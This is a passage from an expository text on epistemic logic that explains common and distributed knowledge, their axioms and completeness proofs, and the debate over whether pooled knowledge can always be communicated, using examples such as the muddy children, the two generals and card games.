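| All three children | 1 | 8 |

Children 1 and 3 have common knowledge that child 2 is clean. Each child's links connect only worlds that differ in that child's own forehead, so no chain of links for children 1 and 3 leads to a world where child 2 is muddy. Once child 2 joins the group, this is no longer common knowledge, because child 2 does not know it.

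### Why common knowledge needs two more principles

Common knowledge, like distributed knowledge, satisfies closure because it means truth in all worlds of a certain set. But like "everyone knows", it does not satisfy inclusion. "Someone knows" fails closure, so distributed knowledge is the only level on the scale that satisfies both.

Common knowledge is harder to describe by axioms because its definition has infinitely many parts, while the formulas of epistemic logic are finite. Logicians use two finite principles instead:

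- The fixed-point axiom: C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ).
- The induction rule: if φ → E_G(ψ ∧ φ) is true at every world of a model, then so is φ → C_G ψ.

By the fixed-point axiom, φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both that φ is true and that φ is common knowledge. Applying the axiom repeatedly to C_G φ yields E_G φ, E² φ and every higher level.

The axiom alone does not determine what common knowledge is. If we interpreted C_G φ as false everywhere, the right-hand side would require everyone to know a contradiction. That is also false everywhere, so the axiom would still hold. Halpern and Moses explain that common knowledge is the greatest solution of this equation, the one true in the most worlds.

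The induction rule can be used to prove that something is common knowledge. Let φ be "the father has publicly announced that at least one child is muddy" and ψ be "at least one child is muddy". Whenever the father has made this announcement, every child knows that he has made it and that it is true. So if φ is true at a world, both φ and ψ are true at every world one link away. Because φ is true at those worlds, the same holds two links away, and so on along every chain. This proves that ψ is common knowledge without the children having to work through "everyone knows", "everyone knows that everyone knows" and each further level in turn.

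Distributed knowledge involves only single links, so it needs no principle about chains. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2020) gives complete axioms for both operators. The only axioms for distributed knowledge are the S5 principles and the principle that a group has whatever distributed knowledge its subgroups have. The fixed-point and induction principles appear only among the axioms for common knowledge.

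### Discovery, publication and the two generals

Fact discovery turns distributed knowledge of a fact into a stronger form of group knowledge, as when a system detects a deadlock. Halpern and Moses distinguish it from fact publication, which makes a fact common knowledge. For example, the designers of a computer network might want to introduce a new convention for messages. They would need to make the convention common knowledge, because it is not enough for each processor to learn it separately.

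In the muddy children puzzle, the father publishes a fact that all the children already know, making it common knowledge. The children's answers then lead to discovery, because children 1 and 3 learn whether their own foreheads are muddy, which was already part of the group's pooled information.

Publication is difficult if messages can get lost, as in the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too.

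General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. Even if it arrives, A does not know this, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation has arrived, and A would have to confirm that. Each delivery adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows". Halpern and Moses show that no number of messages is enough:

1. If no message arrives, neither general attacks.
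2. Suppose that the generals could coordinate an attack with k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived.
3. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the receiver must attack whether or not this message arrives. The message is therefore unnecessary, and k messages would have been enough.
4. Repeating this step, we find that the generals could coordinate an attack without any messages, which contradicts step 1.

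They also prove that if a method guarantees that the generals only attack together, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. No finite level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" is enough for the generals, whereas k muddy children can solve their puzzle with E^k p.

More generally, if any message may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For instance, if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Halpern and Moses obtain a similar result for networks in which every message arrives but may take arbitrarily long. Real generals could still use a method that makes it very likely, though not certain, that both will attack.

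Distributed knowledge does not require any messages. As soon as A intends to propose an attack at dawn and knows it, the two generals have distributed knowledge of A's intention, even if the messenger never gets through.

### Combining the two

Groups can also have knowledge about what other groups could find out by pooling their information. Baltag and Smets define a collection of groups as having common distributed knowledge of φ when each group has distributed knowledge of φ, each has distributed knowledge that every other group has distributed knowledge of φ, and so on without end.

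In one example there are three worlds in a row, and p is true only in the middle one, which is the actual world. Agents a and c cannot tell the middle world from the left one, and agents b and d cannot tell it from the right one. No agent alone knows p. But a can rule out the right world and b can rule out the left one, so together they can identify the actual world, and so can c and d. Each pair could do this whichever of the three worlds was actual, so p is common distributed knowledge between the two pairs.

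Both pairs can have distributed knowledge of p without a and b having distributed knowledge that c and d have distributed knowledge of p. This happens when a and b together cannot rule out a second world in which p is also true, but in which c and d together could not rule out that p is false.

The definition again uses chains, but now each link must be shared by all members of one of the groups. This gives ordinary distributed knowledge when there is only one group, and common knowledge when every group has just one member. Common distributed knowledge therefore has its own fixed-point and induction axioms, with the distributed knowledge of groups in place of the knowledge of individuals. If the groups do not overlap and everyone shares all their information within their own group, a basic fact becomes common knowledge among all the members if and only if it was common distributed knowledge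 before.

*Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge* (Shi 2025) allows the two operations to be repeated and combined in any order. Shi writes a·b for the distributed knowledge of a and b, and a+b for their common knowledge. In Shi's example, Alice plays cards against Bob and Carter with a 52-card deck. Bob and Carter have 25 cards each and share another that both can see. Alice has the remaining card. Alice then looks at the shared card, and Bob and Carter look at hers. Everyone can see who looks at which card.

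Alice now has her own information combined with what was already common knowledge between Bob and Carter, which is a·(b+c). Bob and Carter have each added Alice's information to their own, so their common knowledge is now (a·b)+(a·c). They know more than she does. For example, Bob can work out that Carter has the 25 cards Bob has not seen, while Alice cannot tell how the other 50 cards are divided between the two men.

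This is an instance of the general law that whatever belongs to a·(b+c) also belongs to (a·b)+(a·c). Any link that Alice shares with Bob or Carter belongs both to her own relation and to the relation formed by chains of Bob's and Carter's links, so a chain of such shared links stays within both relations. The converse fails when there are three worlds and Alice confuses only the first and third, Bob only the first and second, and Carter only the second and third. In the first world, a·(b+c) leaves the third world open, because Alice confuses the two and a chain through the second connects them. But Alice shares no link between different worlds with Bob or Carter, so (a·b)+(a·c) leaves only the first world open.

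Shi proves that the laws of lattices (a kind of algebraic structure), a fixed-point axiom, an induction axiom and S5 are together complete for this logic. One of the lattice laws, a·(a+b) = a, means that Alice gains nothing by combining what she knows with what she and Bob have as common knowledge. Shi calls intersection "meet" and the operation for common knowledge "join". This reverses the usage for Aumann's partitions, because Shi orders the relations by inclusion and a smaller relation corresponds to a finer partition.

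Liang and Wáng (2024), in *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge*, compare distributed knowledge, which draws on all the abilities of a group's members, with field knowledge, which draws only on the abilities they share. In their example, Alice and Bob both play musical instruments. Alice is also a philosopher and Bob a mathematician. They have field knowledge that a standard modern piano has 88 keys, because their shared expertise in instruments is enough to establish this. Bob also knows that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, but this depends on his expertise in mathematics, which Alice doesn't share, so it is distributed knowledge but not field knowledge.

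In Liang and Wáng's models, each pair of worlds is labelled with the set of abilities that cannot distinguish them. An agent confuses two worlds if all the agent's abilities are in this set. For distributed knowledge, Liang and Wáng take the union of the members' abilities, and for field knowledge the intersection. Using the union is equivalent to the usual definition of distributed knowledge, although they present it as a departure. The combined abilities fail to distinguish two worlds exactly when every member's abilities fail to do so, and the usual definition also takes the intersection of what the members confuse.

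Field knowledge is new, however. Everyone in a group knows whatever is field knowledge, but Alice and Bob might both know a fact that isn't field knowledge, because they know it through different expertise. Such a fact can even be common knowledge. Liang and Wáng show that field knowledge need not be common knowledge either, but this depends on their not assuming that confusion between worlds is transitive. If it were transitive for every set of abilities, a chain of worlds, each of which Alice or Bob confuses with the next, could never lead to a world that their shared abilities can rule out, so all field knowledge would be common knowledge.

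## The axioms and what they leave open

Inclusion and closure follow from the intersection definition of distributed knowledge. One can also write down principles for D_G that do not mention worlds but are enough to prove everything the definition makes true. However, these principles also hold for groups that have more information than their members combined.

### The axiom system

Fagin and colleagues extend the S5 principles from K_i to D_G and add two principles about how groups are related. The system again includes ordinary propositional logic.

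| Principle | Form | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | (D_G φ ∧ D_G(φ → ψ)) → D_G ψ | A group has the consequences of what it has |
| Generalisation | If φ is provable, so is D_G φ | A group has whatever is provable |
| Factivity | D_G φ → φ | Groups have distributed knowledge only of truths |
| Positive introspection | D_G φ → D_G D_G φ | If a group has φ, it has the information that it has φ |
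| Negative introspection | ¬D_G φ → D_G ¬D_G φ | If a group lacks φ, it has the information that it lacks φ |
| Singleton | D_{i} φ ↔ K_i φ | A group with one member has exactly what that member knows |
| Monotonicity | D_G φ → D_H φ, if G is part of H | A larger group has everything that a smaller group within it has |

Inclusion is not on the list because it follows from the last two principles. Let i be a member of G.

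1. K_i φ. This is an assumption.
2. D_{i} φ. This follows from step 1 by the singleton principle.
3. D_G φ. This follows from step 2 by monotonicity, because {i} is part of G.

The system is therefore enough to derive distributed knowledge of ψ from K_1 φ and K_2(φ → ψ). Monotonicity and closure also let us combine the information of two groups.

Some of the listed principles are redundant, as Wáng and Ågotnes (2020) point out in *Simpler completeness proofs for modal logics with intersection*. Generalisation for groups follows from generalisation for individuals, because if φ is provable, so is K_i φ, and D_G φ then follows by inclusion. Positive introspection follows from the other S5 principles.

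If we assume less about the members, we have to assume less about the group. If K_i is not factive, for example, neither is D_G. But groups do not inherit consistency from their members, because every member may consider some world possible although there is no world that they all consider possible.

Balbiani (2025), in *Intuitionistic modal logics*, keeps closure, monotonicity and the intersection definition but replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which a sentence counts as true only if it has a proof. He drops the equivalence between "φ is compatible with what the group knows" and "the group does not know that φ is false". In the versions that treat knowledge as the result of verification, he also drops factivity and accepts that groups know whatever is true in this proof-based sense.

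### Completeness and complexity

The system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true at every world of every model in which the members' relations are equivalence relations and D_G is defined by their intersection. It is also complete, meaning that it proves every sentence true at all those worlds.

Early work on such results includes a 1986 paper by Fagin and Vardi, *What Can Machines Know?* by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, and a 1992 guide to completeness and complexity by Halpern and Moses. The 1995 textbook only sketches the proof and leaves the details to exercises. According to Wáng and Ågotnes, detailed proofs existed for special cases, such as a language with a single operator for the group of all agents, but a general proof came much later.

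A related question is how hard it is to decide whether a sentence is satisfiable, meaning that it is true at some world of some model. This also tells us how hard it is to recognise the provable sentences, because a sentence is provable exactly if its negation is not satisfiable. Fagin and colleagues give the following results for S5:

| Language | Satisfiability problem |
|---|---|
| K_i for a single agent | NP-complete |
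| K_i for two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with D_G | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with C_G instead | EXPTIME-complete |

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in at most exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

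With one agent, a satisfiable sentence of length m is true in some model with at most m worlds, so one can guess such a model and check it. This no longer works with more agents, since one may have to consider what a thinks b thinks a thinks, and so on. Adding distributed knowledge makes the problem no harder in this classification, because it involves only single links. Adding common knowledge does make it harder, because it involves chains of links of any length. No polynomial-time method can decide satisfiability with C_G, since EXPTIME contains problems that no such method solves. Complexity theorists conjecture that PSPACE also contains such problems.

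### Why the usual completeness proof fails

A set of sentences is consistent if the axioms do not yield a contradiction from it. To prove completeness, it is enough to show that the sentences of any consistent set are all true together at some world of some model. If φ is not provable, then "not φ" is consistent, so φ is false at some world of some model. For a language with only K_i, the usual proof goes as follows.

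1. Extend the consistent set until it is maximal, so that it contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ. Such a set describes a world as completely as the language allows.
2. Build a model with exactly one world for each maximal consistent set. A basic fact holds at a world if the set contains it.
3. Let R_i link Γ to Δ if Δ contains every φ for which Γ contains K_i φ.
4. Show that a sentence is true at Γ exactly if Γ contains it.

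If the language also has D_G, the last step fails. We could define a relation R_G in the same way as R_i, linking Γ to Δ if Δ contains every φ for which Γ contains D_G φ. By inclusion, whenever R_G links two worlds, all the members' relations link them. But the members' relations may all link two worlds that R_G does not, because two maximal consistent sets can agree on all sentences of the forms K_a φ and K_b φ and still differ on D_{a,b} φ.

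Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a card marked 0 or 1, and each sees only their own card. The only basic fact in the language, p, is that the digits match. In the world (0, 1), Ann has 0 and Ben has 1.

| World | Do the digits match? | Ann considers possible | Ben considers possible | Both consider possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | No | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
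| (1, 0) | No | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | Yes | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Neither of them ever knows whether the digits match, but together they always have this information. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the model unchanged, so exactly the same sentences are true at (0, 0) and (1, 1). We call the set of these sentences Γ. For the same reason, (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a set of true sentences, which we call Δ.

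The usual model has only one world for Γ and one for Δ. Ann's relation links them because, in any world, she considers both a match and a mismatch possible. Ben's relation links them too. Since p is false at Δ, the intersection definition makes D_{a,b} p false at Γ, even though Γ contains D_{a,b} p.

At (0, 0), the mismatch Ann considers possible is (0, 1), and the one Ben considers possible is (1, 0). These are different worlds with the same description, but the usual model has only one world for each description.

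### Making copies of worlds

The solution is to allow several copies of a world. The older version of the proof begins with a pseudomodel, a term used by Ågotnes and Alechina (2018) in *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge*. A pseudomodel has a separate equivalence relation R_G for every group G, and D_G φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world to which R_G links it. If G has only one member, R_G must be that member's relation, and if G is part of H, R_H may link only worlds that R_G also links.

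These conditions correspond to the singleton and monotonicity principles, so the maximal consistent sets with their relations R_G form a pseudomodel. A sentence is true at a set exactly if the set contains it. In the example with the two cards, this pseudomodel contains the worlds Γ and Δ. Ann's and Ben's relations both link Γ and Δ, but the relation for the pair links each world only to itself.

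The remaining step is to turn the pseudomodel into a genuine model, where the group's relation is the intersection of its members' relations, without changing which sentences are true. Logicians do this by "unravelling" the pseudomodel into a tree and then "folding" the tree.

1. Choose a world to start from. The worlds of the tree are all the finite paths that begin there, where every step goes from one world to another (or back to the same one) along some relation R_G and has the group G as its label.
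2. The basic facts at a path are those of the world where it ends. Two paths that end in the same world are two copies of it.
3. To fold the tree, discard the separate relations for groups. An agent's new relation links two paths if one can get from one to the other, forwards or backwards, by steps whose labels all include that agent.
4. In a tree, there is only one route between two paths that never doubles back. If Ann's relation and Ben's relation both link two paths, they do so along the same route, so every label on it includes both Ann and Ben. The group's old relation R_{a,b} therefore links the worlds where the two paths end.

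If we start from Γ in the example, a step labelled {a} leads to a copy of Δ that Ann cannot tell from the start, and a step labelled {b} leads to another copy that Ben cannot tell from the start. There is no copy of Δ that both consider possible, so D_{a,b} p is true at the start, as it should be. The tree is infinite, but the original model with four worlds also keeps two copies of Δ apart, as (0, 1) and (1, 0).

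Wáng and Ågotnes found the two-stage procedure hard to adapt to other logics, so they built a tree directly from maximal consistent sets. Each world is a path such as Γ₀, G₁, Γ₁, G₂, Γ₂, where Γ₁ contains every φ for which Γ₀ contains D_{G₁} φ, and Γ₂ contains every φ for which Γ₁ contains D_{G₂} φ. Agent i considers path t possible at path s if the two paths share a beginning and every group after it, in both paths, includes i.

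They then prove that a sentence is true at a path exactly if the last set of the path contains it. For D_G φ, there are two cases:

- Suppose that the last set does not contain D_G φ. Take all the sentences ψ for which it contains D_G ψ. They do not imply φ, since otherwise D_G φ would be in the set by closure. So some maximal consistent set Δ contains all of them together with "not φ". If we extend the path by G and Δ, we get a world that all members of G consider possible and where φ is false.
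- Suppose that the last set does contain D_G φ, and that all members of G consider path t possible. All labels on the route to t then include the whole of G. By monotonicity and introspection, D_G φ is in every set along this route, whether the steps lead forwards or backwards. The last set of t therefore contains D_G φ and, by factivity, φ.

The method also works for several weaker logics, including some for which Wáng and Ågotnes knew of no earlier completeness proof. They extend it to common knowledge too, but there it shows completeness only for single sentences or finite sets. No method can cover all infinite sets. For example, the set containing "p is not common knowledge" and E^k p for every k has no model, but every finite part of it has one. Since a proof can use only finitely many sentences, no proof can derive a contradiction from the set.

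### What no axiom can express

In every pseudomodel, R_G lies within the intersection of the members' relations, because {i} is a subset of G for every member i. But R_G may be smaller than the intersection, as it is for Ann and Ben in the two-world pseudomodel.

No further axiom could rule this out, which modal logicians express by saying that intersection is not definable. Suppose an axiom held exactly where the group's relation is the whole intersection. It would hold in the model with four worlds, whatever basic facts we assigned to them. Now take any assignment of facts to Γ and Δ in the pseudomodel. We can copy it to the model with four worlds by giving (0, 0) and (1, 1) the facts of Γ, and the other two worlds the facts of Δ. The same sentences are then true at a world and its copies, so the axiom would also hold in the pseudomodel, where the group's relation is smaller than the intersection.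 This contradicts the assumption.

On Halpern and Moses's definition, a group can distinguish two worlds if and only if one of its members can. The axioms express the "if" but not the "only if", so they set a minimum for what a group knows but no maximum, except that whatever it knows must be true. They even allow every group with two or more members to have distributed knowledge of all truths, however little the members know.

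This does not affect the argument for closure, which needs only the "if". The axioms are also complete, so no sentence is missing from them. But someone can accept all of them without accepting that a group's information comes only from its members. Full communication is a separate question, since it can fail even when the group's relation is exactly the intersection.

### Groups with more than their members combined

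For a long time, pseudomodels were mainly a tool for completeness proofs. Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues study them for their own sake in *Semi-simplicial Set Models for Distributed Knowledge* (2023). They mention one earlier paper that did the same, in which Baltag and Smets model what can be observed in quantum systems.

Their main example is a network of three sensors with overlapping fields of view. Each sensor can only count the targets it sees, and each counts one. They may all see the same target, or there may be two or three different ones. No sensor can tell any of the five possible situations apart, so the intersection of their relations does not distinguish these situations either. Goubault and colleagues then suppose that any group of sensors can jointly determine whether its members all see the same target. The table shows what each pair can find out under this assumption.

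| Situation | Targets | Sensors 1 and 2 | Sensors 1 and 3 | Sensors 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three see the same target | 1 | Same | Same | Same |
| Only 1 and 2 see the same target | 2 | Same | Different | Different |
| Only 1 and 3 see the same target | 2 | Different | Same | Different |
| Only 2 and 3 see the same target | 2 | Different | Different | Same |
| Each sees a different target | 3 | Different | Different | Different |

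No two rows have the same results for all three pairs. By monotonicity, the three sensors together have all the information each pair has, so they can identify the situation and the number of targets. A pair cannot always do this. For example, if sensors 1 and 2 see the same target, they cannot tell whether sensor 3 sees it too.

These models also have a geometric version. A world with three agents is a triangle, and each corner represents one agent's view. If an agent has the same view in two worlds, the two triangles share that agent's corner. An edge represents the joint view of the two agents at its ends. In earlier models of this kind, triangles that share two corners also share the edge between them. Goubault and colleagues drop this requirement, so two agents can each have the same view in two worlds while their joint view differs.

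They also allow for agents that are absent from some worlds, such as processors that have crashed. An absent agent considers no world possible and therefore "knows" everything, including contradictions. A group is "alive" at a world if it does not have distributed knowledge of a contradiction there. The axioms are as follows, again with generalisation and propositional logic:

- Closure, positive introspection and monotonicity, as in the textbook.
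- Symmetry: φ → D_G ¬D_G ¬φ. If φ is true, the group has the information that it does not have "not φ".
- Union: if G is alive and H is alive, then so is the group that combines them.

Factivity holds only for groups that are alive. If we add the axiom that all agents are always alive, factivity holds without exception and the logic is S5 again. Requiring the group's relation to be the intersection of its members' relations does not call for a new axiom. Goubault and colleagues prove this by unravelling, much as in the completeness proof for S5.

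The same result makes it harder to say what it means for a group to have more information than its members combined. For every model of this kind, there is another in which the group's relation is the intersection and the same sentences are true at corresponding worlds. One could say, for instance, that each sensor might have an image of its target as well as a count, and that comparing the images would show whether two sensors have the same target. If we include the images in the sensors' views, the intersection definition gives the right result. Similarly, the two-world model in which Ann and Ben as a pair know more than their combined information gives them is equivalent to the four-world model in which each of them can see a digit that no sentence of the language mentions.

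So no sentence about facts, individual knowledge and distributed knowledge can show that a group has extra information of its own, because its members might instead have information that the language cannot express. Goubault and colleagues still prefer their own models for cases like the sensors, because unravelling hides the geometry of the overlapping fields and replaces five worlds with infinitely many. Having infinitely many worlds is a serious drawback when a computer has to check a sentence against the model.

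Cachin, Lehnherr and Studer defend a similar idea in *Synergistic Knowledge* (2023). They object that the usual account considers only what the agents know individually and ignores relations between them. Their example is a consensus object, a shared device that lets the processes in a network agree on a common value. The processes may be able to find out more by using it together than their separate views determine.

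### Knowing how to do something together

A group may also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) use the standard axioms for distributed knowledge in a logic of blame. In their example, a truck with failed brakes and a car are approaching an intersection. The driver of the car can avoid a collision either by slowing down or by accelerating, but which will work depends on the truck's exact speed, which she doesn't know. She slows down, and they collide. Accelerating would have prevented the collision, but she didn't know that, so Naumov and Tao do not blame her.

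They define a group as blameworthy for an outcome if the outcome occurs and there was a joint action that, according to the group's distributed knowledge, would have prevented it. Oddly, if a passenger had noticed the truck's exact speed but said nothing, and the driver had no idea that the passenger knew it, the two would be blameworthy as a pair, although neither would be blameworthy alone. Saying that their combined information settles what the driver should have done is different from holding them responsible for not using it.

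Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, ask when a group knows how to achieve something in several steps. They use the ordinary intersection definition for knowledge of facts, so a group has no more information than its members combined. But it may have more actions. They distinguish three cases:

- Nobody can move a heavy couch around a corner alone, but two people can do it by each taking one end. This action belongs to the pair and is not a combination of things that each could do independently.
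- One mathematician knows how to prove a lemma, and another knows how to prove a theorem from it. Together they know how to prove the theorem, by using actions that each already has, one after the other.
- Two doctors can each treat one of a patient's two illnesses. If the treatments do not interfere with each other, the doctors can cure both illnesses by giving both treatments at once.

A group knows how to achieve φ, written Kh_G φ, if it has a strategy made up of such actions and has distributed knowledge that the strategy will end and make φ true. In an extended version of the medical example, the right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient also has the other. Each doctor has diagnosed one illness and is unsure about the other, so neither knows how to cure even the illness she has diagnosed. Their combined information implies that the patient has both illnesses, so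 together they know how to cure both.

Some of the axioms resemble those for D_G. If a group knows how to achieve φ, so does every group that contains it. If a group has distributed knowledge that φ is already true, it knows how to achieve φ by doing nothing. If it knows how to reach a point where it will know how to achieve φ, it already knows how to achieve φ. Liu and Wang prove that their system is complete by unravelling the actions as well as the accessibility relations.

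Closure, however, fails for knowing how. I may know how to spend this evening at home and how to spend it at the theatre without knowing how to do both. A weaker principle holds: if φ implies ψ at every world of the model, a group that knows how to achieve φ also knows how to achieve ψ.

If G has distributed knowledge of φ and H has distributed knowledge of ψ, the combined group has distributed knowledge of both. But if G knows how to achieve φ and H knows how to achieve ψ, the combined group may not know how to achieve both, even if G and H have no members in common. Liu and Wang point out that the strategies may take different numbers of steps, so that φ and ψ are never true at the same time, or the actions may be incompatible, as when one group has to open a door and the other has to close it. Known facts cannot conflict in this way, because they are all true at the actual world and combining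 them does not change it.

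## Pooled knowledge the members cannot put into words, 1995 to 2007

In the gossip example, Alice and Charlie could find out that Bob loves Susan by telling each other what they know. Some groups with distributed knowledge of a fact cannot discover it this way. *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed* (van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, 1995) shows that, under the intersection definition, a group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that does not follow from all the sentences its members know, taken together.

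### Three scientists at a conference

Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer begin with three computer scientists who are trying to prove that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The first has proved one lemma, and the second has proved another. The third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the conjecture. None of them knows that P ≠ NP, but they could conclude it if they shared their results.

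Van der Hoek and colleagues think such an exchange must always be possible. They find it "questionable whether group knowledge is of any use" if the members cannot turn it into one member's knowledge. If the three scientists had no way to combine their results into a proof, it would be unclear in what sense the proof was distributed among them. Van der Hoek and colleagues also have in mind software agents that send each other sentences. Such an agent can become Halpern and Moses's wise man only if the conclusion follows from the sentences it receives.

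They call this requirement the principle of full communication. A group's pooled sentences at a given world are all the sentences that at least one member knows there. They entail φ if φ is true at every world of every model where all of them are true. The principle is that if D_G φ is true at a world, then the pooled sentences of G at that world entail φ.

Conversely, a group always has distributed knowledge of whatever its members' pooled sentences entail, because those sentences are true in every world that all members consider possible. The only question is therefore whether a group can also have distributed knowledge of something its pooled sentences do not entail.

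The pooled sentences, which we can call basic sentences, may be about basic facts and what individual agents know, but not about distributed knowledge. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, explain that the definition would otherwise be circular. In some situations, the members could learn φ only if one of them told the others that φ is distributed knowledge. Then φ would be distributed knowledge if and only if it was distributed knowledge, so the definition would not determine whether it was.

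Although the members may know infinitely many sentences, each of them needs to contribute only one. If the pooled sentences entail φ, some finite number of them do, and each member can join their own into one sentence with "and". Galimullin and Kuijer point out that this fails if the sentences can mention common knowledge, because a sentence may then follow from an infinite set without following from any finite part of it.

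In an extended version of the paper, van der Hoek and colleagues also try to state the requirement in terms of what one can derive from a set of premises. They go through 64 ways to do this, and in 49 the requirement holds, but only for trivial reasons. For example, suppose we may use the premises again when we derive φ from the members' sentences. Whatever a group has distributed knowledge of is true, so premises that imply D_G φ also imply φ, and the members' sentences aren't needed.

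The requirement fails in the other 15. One difficulty is that premises can leave open who knows what. If agent 1 or agent 2 knows p, the two have distributed knowledge of p. But in some situations only agent 1 knows p and in others only agent 2 does, so we cannot say in advance what each would contribute. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore ask, for each situation, whether the sentences the members know there entail φ.

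### A counterexample with four worlds

Even this version of the principle fails. The original counterexample has six worlds, but *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (Roelofsen, 2005) gives one with four: w, x, y and z. It has two agents, a and b, and one basic fact, p, which is true only at w and z. Agent a's cells are {w, x} and {y, z}, and agent b's are {w, y} and {x, z}.

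This is the same model as the one for Ann and Ben, who each see only their own card, marked 0 or 1. Ann is a, Ben is b, and p is "the digits match". The worlds w, x, y and z are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose that w is the actual world.

1. The intersection of {w, x} and {w, y} is {w}, and p is true at w, so the agents have distributed knowledge of p.
2. The same basic sentences are true at w and z, and the same ones are true at x and y, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves the model unchanged.
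3. Every cell of either agent contains one of the worlds w and z and one of the worlds x and y. An agent therefore knows a basic sentence exactly if it is true in all four worlds.
4. The two agents therefore know exactly the same basic sentences, and pooling these sentences adds nothing to what each agent knows already.
5. Neither agent knows p, because p is false at x and y.
6. The pooled sentences do not entail p either, because all of them are true at x, where p is false.

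If Ann and Ben can use only this language, they cannot find out whether their digits match, however long they talk. Ben already knows everything Ann can truthfully say she knows. Mentioning distributed knowledge would not help them. Both already know that their combined information settles whether p is true, but this holds in all four worlds, so saying it rules none of them out.

Van der Hoek and colleagues direct their counterexample against a claim in Borghuis's dissertation that a group's pooled knowledge is precisely what the participants in a dialogue could conclude. Mark Ryan pointed out to them that two of their six worlds were unnecessary, but they kept both so that readers would not suspect that this principle fails only for groups that know everything. In the version with four worlds, the pair can always identify the actual world and therefore has distributed knowledge of every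 truth. In the version with six, the pair cannot tell the actual world from one of the extra ones, and the principle still fails.

### Merging worlds that no sentence tells apart

Logicians usually regard two worlds as equivalent if they are bisimilar. This means that there is a way of pairing worlds, called a bisimulation, that pairs these two and meets two conditions whenever it pairs any worlds s and t:

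- The same basic facts hold in s and t.
- For every agent, each world that the agent considers possible at s has a partner that the agent considers possible at t, and vice versa.

Bisimilar worlds make the same basic sentences true, and in finite models the converse also holds.

In the model with four worlds, w is bisimilar to z, and x is bisimilar to y. Merging each pair gives a model with two worlds, u and v, where p is true at u and false at v. Both agents consider both worlds possible.

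| | Four worlds, at w | Two worlds, at u |
|---|---|---|
| Agent a considers possible | w, x | u, v |
| Agent b considers possible | w, y | u, v |
| Both consider possible | w | u, v |
| Does a or b know p? | No | No |
| Is p distributed knowledge? | Yes | No |

After merging, the agents therefore no longer have distributed knowledge of p, although w and u are bisimilar and make the same basic sentences true. As in the usual completeness proof, the two worlds where p is false have become a single world that neither agent can rule out.

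One can take this as a reason either to change the definition of distributed knowledge or to think that bisimilar worlds may differ in important ways. In *Bisimulations on Planet Kripke*, Gerbrandy (1999) collects results that support treating bisimilar models as the same, and introduces "combined knowledge", which is similar to distributed knowledge but distinct from it. In *Contraction Semantics for Distributed Knowledge*, Roelofsen and Wang (2005) propose merging all bisimilar worlds before taking the intersection. They prove that, in finite models, a group then has distributed knowledge of exactly what its pooled sentences entail.

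This gives the result that van der Hoek and colleagues wanted, but it is hard to justify for Ann and Ben, because we have to merge (0, 0) with (1, 1) even though Ann holds a different card in each and can see her card. Roelofsen calls the same idea "nothing but a technical trick" in *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited* (2005), a draft dated a month before the joint paper.

### Where the extra information comes from

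The explanation in Roelofsen's thesis is that an agent's information state can exclude a world where every sentence the agent knows is true. At w, agent a does not consider y possible, even though every sentence a knows is true at y. The same holds for b and x.

| World | Is p true? | Does a consider it possible at w? | Does b consider it possible at w? | Are all pooled sentences true there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
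| w | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| y | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| z | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The intersection definition removes every world that some member can rule out, which leaves only w. If we go by the pooled sentences instead, all four worlds remain.

Whenever the pair excludes a world, at least one member excludes it too, but the members have no sentence with which to pass this on. The pair therefore has no more information than its members combined, unlike in the example of the three sensors, where groups of sensors could jointly detect whether they saw the same target.

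### Models in which the two definitions agree

The two definitions agree in many models, including the game with three cards. Several authors have tried to say which models these are.

Van der Hoek and colleagues gave the first answer in 1995. They call a model distinguishing if, for any two of its worlds, some sentence is true in one and false in the other. They prove that full communication holds in every finite distinguishing model. The proof works because the members can describe their information states to one another. Roelofsen and Wang give a short version of the proof, which goes as follows for two members, a and b.

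1. For each world, there is a sentence that is true there and nowhere else in the model. To construct it, we take, for every other world, a sentence that is true here and false there, and we join all these sentences with "and". This is possible because there are only finitely many worlds.
2. By joining such descriptions with "or", we can describe any set of worlds. Let α describe a's information state at w and let β describe b's. Then a knows α, and b knows β.
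3. Suppose that φ is true in every world that both consider possible at w. Then "if α and β, then φ" is true in every world of the model, so both agents know it.
4. The sentences α, β and "if α and β, then φ" together entail φ. Since at least one agent knows each of them, the pooled sentences entail φ.

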